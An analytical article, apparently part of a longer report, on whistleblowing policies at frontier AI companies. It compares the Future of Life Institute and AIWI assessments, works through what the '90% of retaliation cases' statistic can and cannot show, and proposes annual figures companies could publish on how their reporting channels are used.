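Meta's case shows why the track record matters. The Future of Life Institute described Meta's policy scores as "reasonable but undermined" by its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed the agreement when she left and later wrote a critical memoir. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Although her memoir is not an AI safety report, the fine is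 a better guide than a score of 4.7 to what employees risk by criticising Meta in public.

However, an allegation does not prove that a company retaliated. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, told an employment tribunal that the company had made her redundant after she reported a manager. According to the Future of Life Institute, a judge dismissed all three of her claims.

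The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. OpenAI's C therefore doesn't reflect the October dismissals.

### AIWI's levels and its review of OpenAI

AIWI grades companies only on transparency. A company at Level 0 has disclosed little more than that it has a policy. AIWI's campaign asks companies to publish the policy, which is Level 1, and then evidence of how their whistleblowing system performs, which is Level 2. A company could reach Level 2 even if that evidence showed widespread retaliation.

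All six companies in AIWI's comparison have reached Level 0, and none has reached Level 2. AIWI's ratings page lists only OpenAI at Level 1. The page still shows Anthropic's policy as unpublished, although AIWI reported its publication in December 2025, so the date of any rating matters.

AIWI assessed the quality of OpenAI's policy in a separate review. It sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version. In January 2026, it judged that the revised policy had significantly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical.

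The details are less favorable than that tally. AIWI describes two of the three critical improvements, OpenAI's larger role for Compliance and its new category for AI safety concerns, as only partial answers to AIWI's criticisms. It does not qualify the third, the new deadlines, in this way. Five of the 13 recommendations remained unmet or unclear. AIWI called the assessment preliminary and based it on the wording of the policy, not on evidence of how OpenAI applies it.

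AIWI measured the 2024 policy against the EU whistleblower directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. ISO 37002 played a less direct part, through the expert reviewer Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convened the group that developed the standard. The other reviewers were whistleblower advocates, a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation, and an employment lawyer who specialises in wrongful termination. The reviewers know how reporting systems fail, but none was assigned to argue the employer's side.

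AIWI also has an interest in the result. It campaigns for companies to publish their policies and helps whistleblowers find lawyers and money, which gives it a reason to emphasise the dangers of reporting without help. Still, it praised OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing their policies, and warned readers not to conclude from its criticisms that OpenAI's system is weaker than its competitors'.

The two assessments are not independent. AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality and used data from the institute's index in its own review of OpenAI. Stuart Russell sits on the institute's panel and backed AIWI's campaign. Agreement between the two organisations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected assessors would be.

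### What companies disclose about use

Neither assessment can show whether people use or trust the channels. The Future of Life Institute's survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing, but none covers how many reports a company received or what the outcomes were. Adding questions on both would be an easy improvement.

Anthropic has disclosed the most, but it isn't much. According to AIWI, the company informally shared some information about how its reporting system is used during a review of its RSP with METR. AIWI doesn't give any figures from that disclosure. It may be referring to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. An informal disclosure is a poor substitute for regular figures, because outsiders can't use it to see whether the system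 is getting better or worse.

Anthropic has also promised to monitor compliance with its whistleblower policy through "both internal and external reviews". AIWI considers Anthropic the first frontier AI company to make this commitment publicly. Anthropic would become the first to reach Level 2 if it published the results, but it has not specified what it measures.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
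|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Some information on use, given informally | Nothing public |
| Share of anonymous reports | No regular figure | Nothing public |
| Outcomes | No regular figure | Nothing public |
| Retaliation complaints | No regular figure | Nothing public |
| Staff awareness and trust | No regular figure | Nothing public |

The only evidence on staff awareness comes from AIWI's interviews and its anonymous survey of insiders, for which it gives no numbers. One person expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If many staff share that fear, a company could truthfully say it had never dismissed a whistleblower even though its staff were too afraid to use its reporting channel.

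Companies in other industries publish more about their whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study that found 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on these cases, usually in their annual reports. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish such figures every year. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three. But Google came first in the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 scores, so its position depends heavily on who assesses it and what evidence they use.

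The California Attorney General is due to publish annual figures on SB 53 reports from 2027, but they won't cover people who report only to their employer.

### Does reporting internally raise the risk of retaliation?

AIWI says that over 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally, and attributes the figure to research by Kohn and colleagues on corporate cases under federal whistleblower laws. A month earlier, it had given the figure as 95% of retaliation cases documented by the SEC. AIWI does not give the number of cases or the years covered for either figure.

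The lead researcher is presumably Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer who, according to AIWI, heads the National Whistleblower Center. The centre advises people to avoid internal channels, so the statistic and the advice probably come from the same source. If so, they don't confirm each other, though the figure may still be correct.

Even if the figure is accurate, it can't show how risky internal reporting is. Suppose 1,000 people report misconduct, and their employers retaliate against 100 of them. Of those 100, 90 had reported internally first. The risk depends on how many of the 1,000 did so:

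| Reported internally first | Went straight outside | Retaliation after internal report | Retaliation after going straight outside | Risk of reporting internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 90 (18%) | 10 (2%) | Nine times as high |
| 750 | 250 | 90 (12%) | 10 (4%) | Three times as high |
| 900 | 100 | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | The same |
| 950 | 50 | 90 (9.5%) | 10 (20%) | Less than half as high |

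In every row, 90% of the retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally, retaliation is equally common for both channels. If more than 90% do, people who go straight outside the company face retaliation more often.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The SEC's 2021 figure of 75% for internal reporting matches the second row, but it covers only people who received whistleblower awards, all of whom eventually went to the SEC. It leaves out people whose employers fixed the problem and people who gave up after an internal report. The share of all whistleblowers who start internally is therefore probably above 75%, which would make the added risk smaller than the second row suggests.

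Even with better counts, it would be hard to compare the risk of retaliation for reporting internally with the risk for reporting to an agency. People who go straight to an agency may have stronger evidence, have already left the company, or report anonymously through a lawyer. Some report internally, get no answer and then go to an agency, and their employer may punish them for the second report rather than the first. To measure the risk properly, a researcher would have to follow people who reported similar concerns through different channels and count how many suffered retaliation.

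A better argument for caution than the percentage is that the employer knows who made a named internal report, but may not know who made a confidential report to an agency.

### The case for and against internal channels

The National Whistleblower Center's advice to avoid internal channels makes most sense for someone reporting securities fraud. The SEC can investigate and pays awards, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects her from retaliation only if she has reported to the SEC.

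It fits AI safety less well. A researcher who fears a lawful but dangerous launch may find no authority that could act in time, while her company could delay the launch the same day. If she avoids internal channels, she may be safer, but the launch will probably go ahead. Kohn doesn't reject internal channels entirely. According to AIWI, he and a colleague have stressed the importance of making them mandatory in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

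There is also evidence that internal channels work. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies that received more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This suggests that many reports can be a good sign, because they may mean that staff trust the system and managers learn about problems early. But the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, because well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer scandals.

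AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. This is encouraging, but the figures leave out damage from misconduct that nobody reported or discovered.

These findings are compatible with the centre's advice. The university and EQS looked at what companies gain from reports, while the centre is concerned with what happens to the people who make them. A company can avoid a fine thanks to a whistleblower and still dismiss her, so the evidence gives companies a good reason to build internal channels without showing that employees can use them safely.

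### Figures a company could publish

Large developers could resolve much of this uncertainty with data they should already have, since SB 53 makes them share reports with their directors every quarter. AIWI and the Future of Life Institute both suggest measures of how well a system works. A useful annual set, which adds a few comparisons to theirs, would be:

- the number of reports per 1,000 staff and contractors, by broad subject
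- the share of reports that were anonymous, compared with earlier years
- the typical time to acknowledge a report and to close it
- the number of reports the company substantiated, rejected or could not investigate, and how often it changed something as a result
- the number of retaliation complaints and how many it upheld
- the share of named reporters who had left a year later, compared with colleagues in similar jobs
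- how satisfied reporters were with the process, and how many appealed
- the share of staff who know how to report and believe they could do so without punishment.

A company could publish these figures without naming anyone or describing a case, but small numbers could still expose someone. If a company reported a single retaliation complaint from its biosecurity team, most of the team would know who had made it. The company could avoid this by combining several years of data, using broad categories and replacing very small numbers with "fewer than five".

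Readers would have to interpret the figures carefully, because a rise in anonymous reports might mean either that staff have become more afraid or that they have learned that the hotline exists. The staff survey would help show which explanation is right. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree in the survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

The departure figure would be the most useful to someone deciding whether to report. Suppose 60 people reported under their own names over three years, and 12 of them left within a year of reporting. If 10% of similar colleagues left over the same period, the company would have expected about six departures. The six extra departures would give the board a reason to investigate, though they wouldn't prove retaliation, since people who report problems may already be unhappy at work. An employee considering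 a report could also judge her own risk better from this comparison than from the claim about 90% of retaliation cases.
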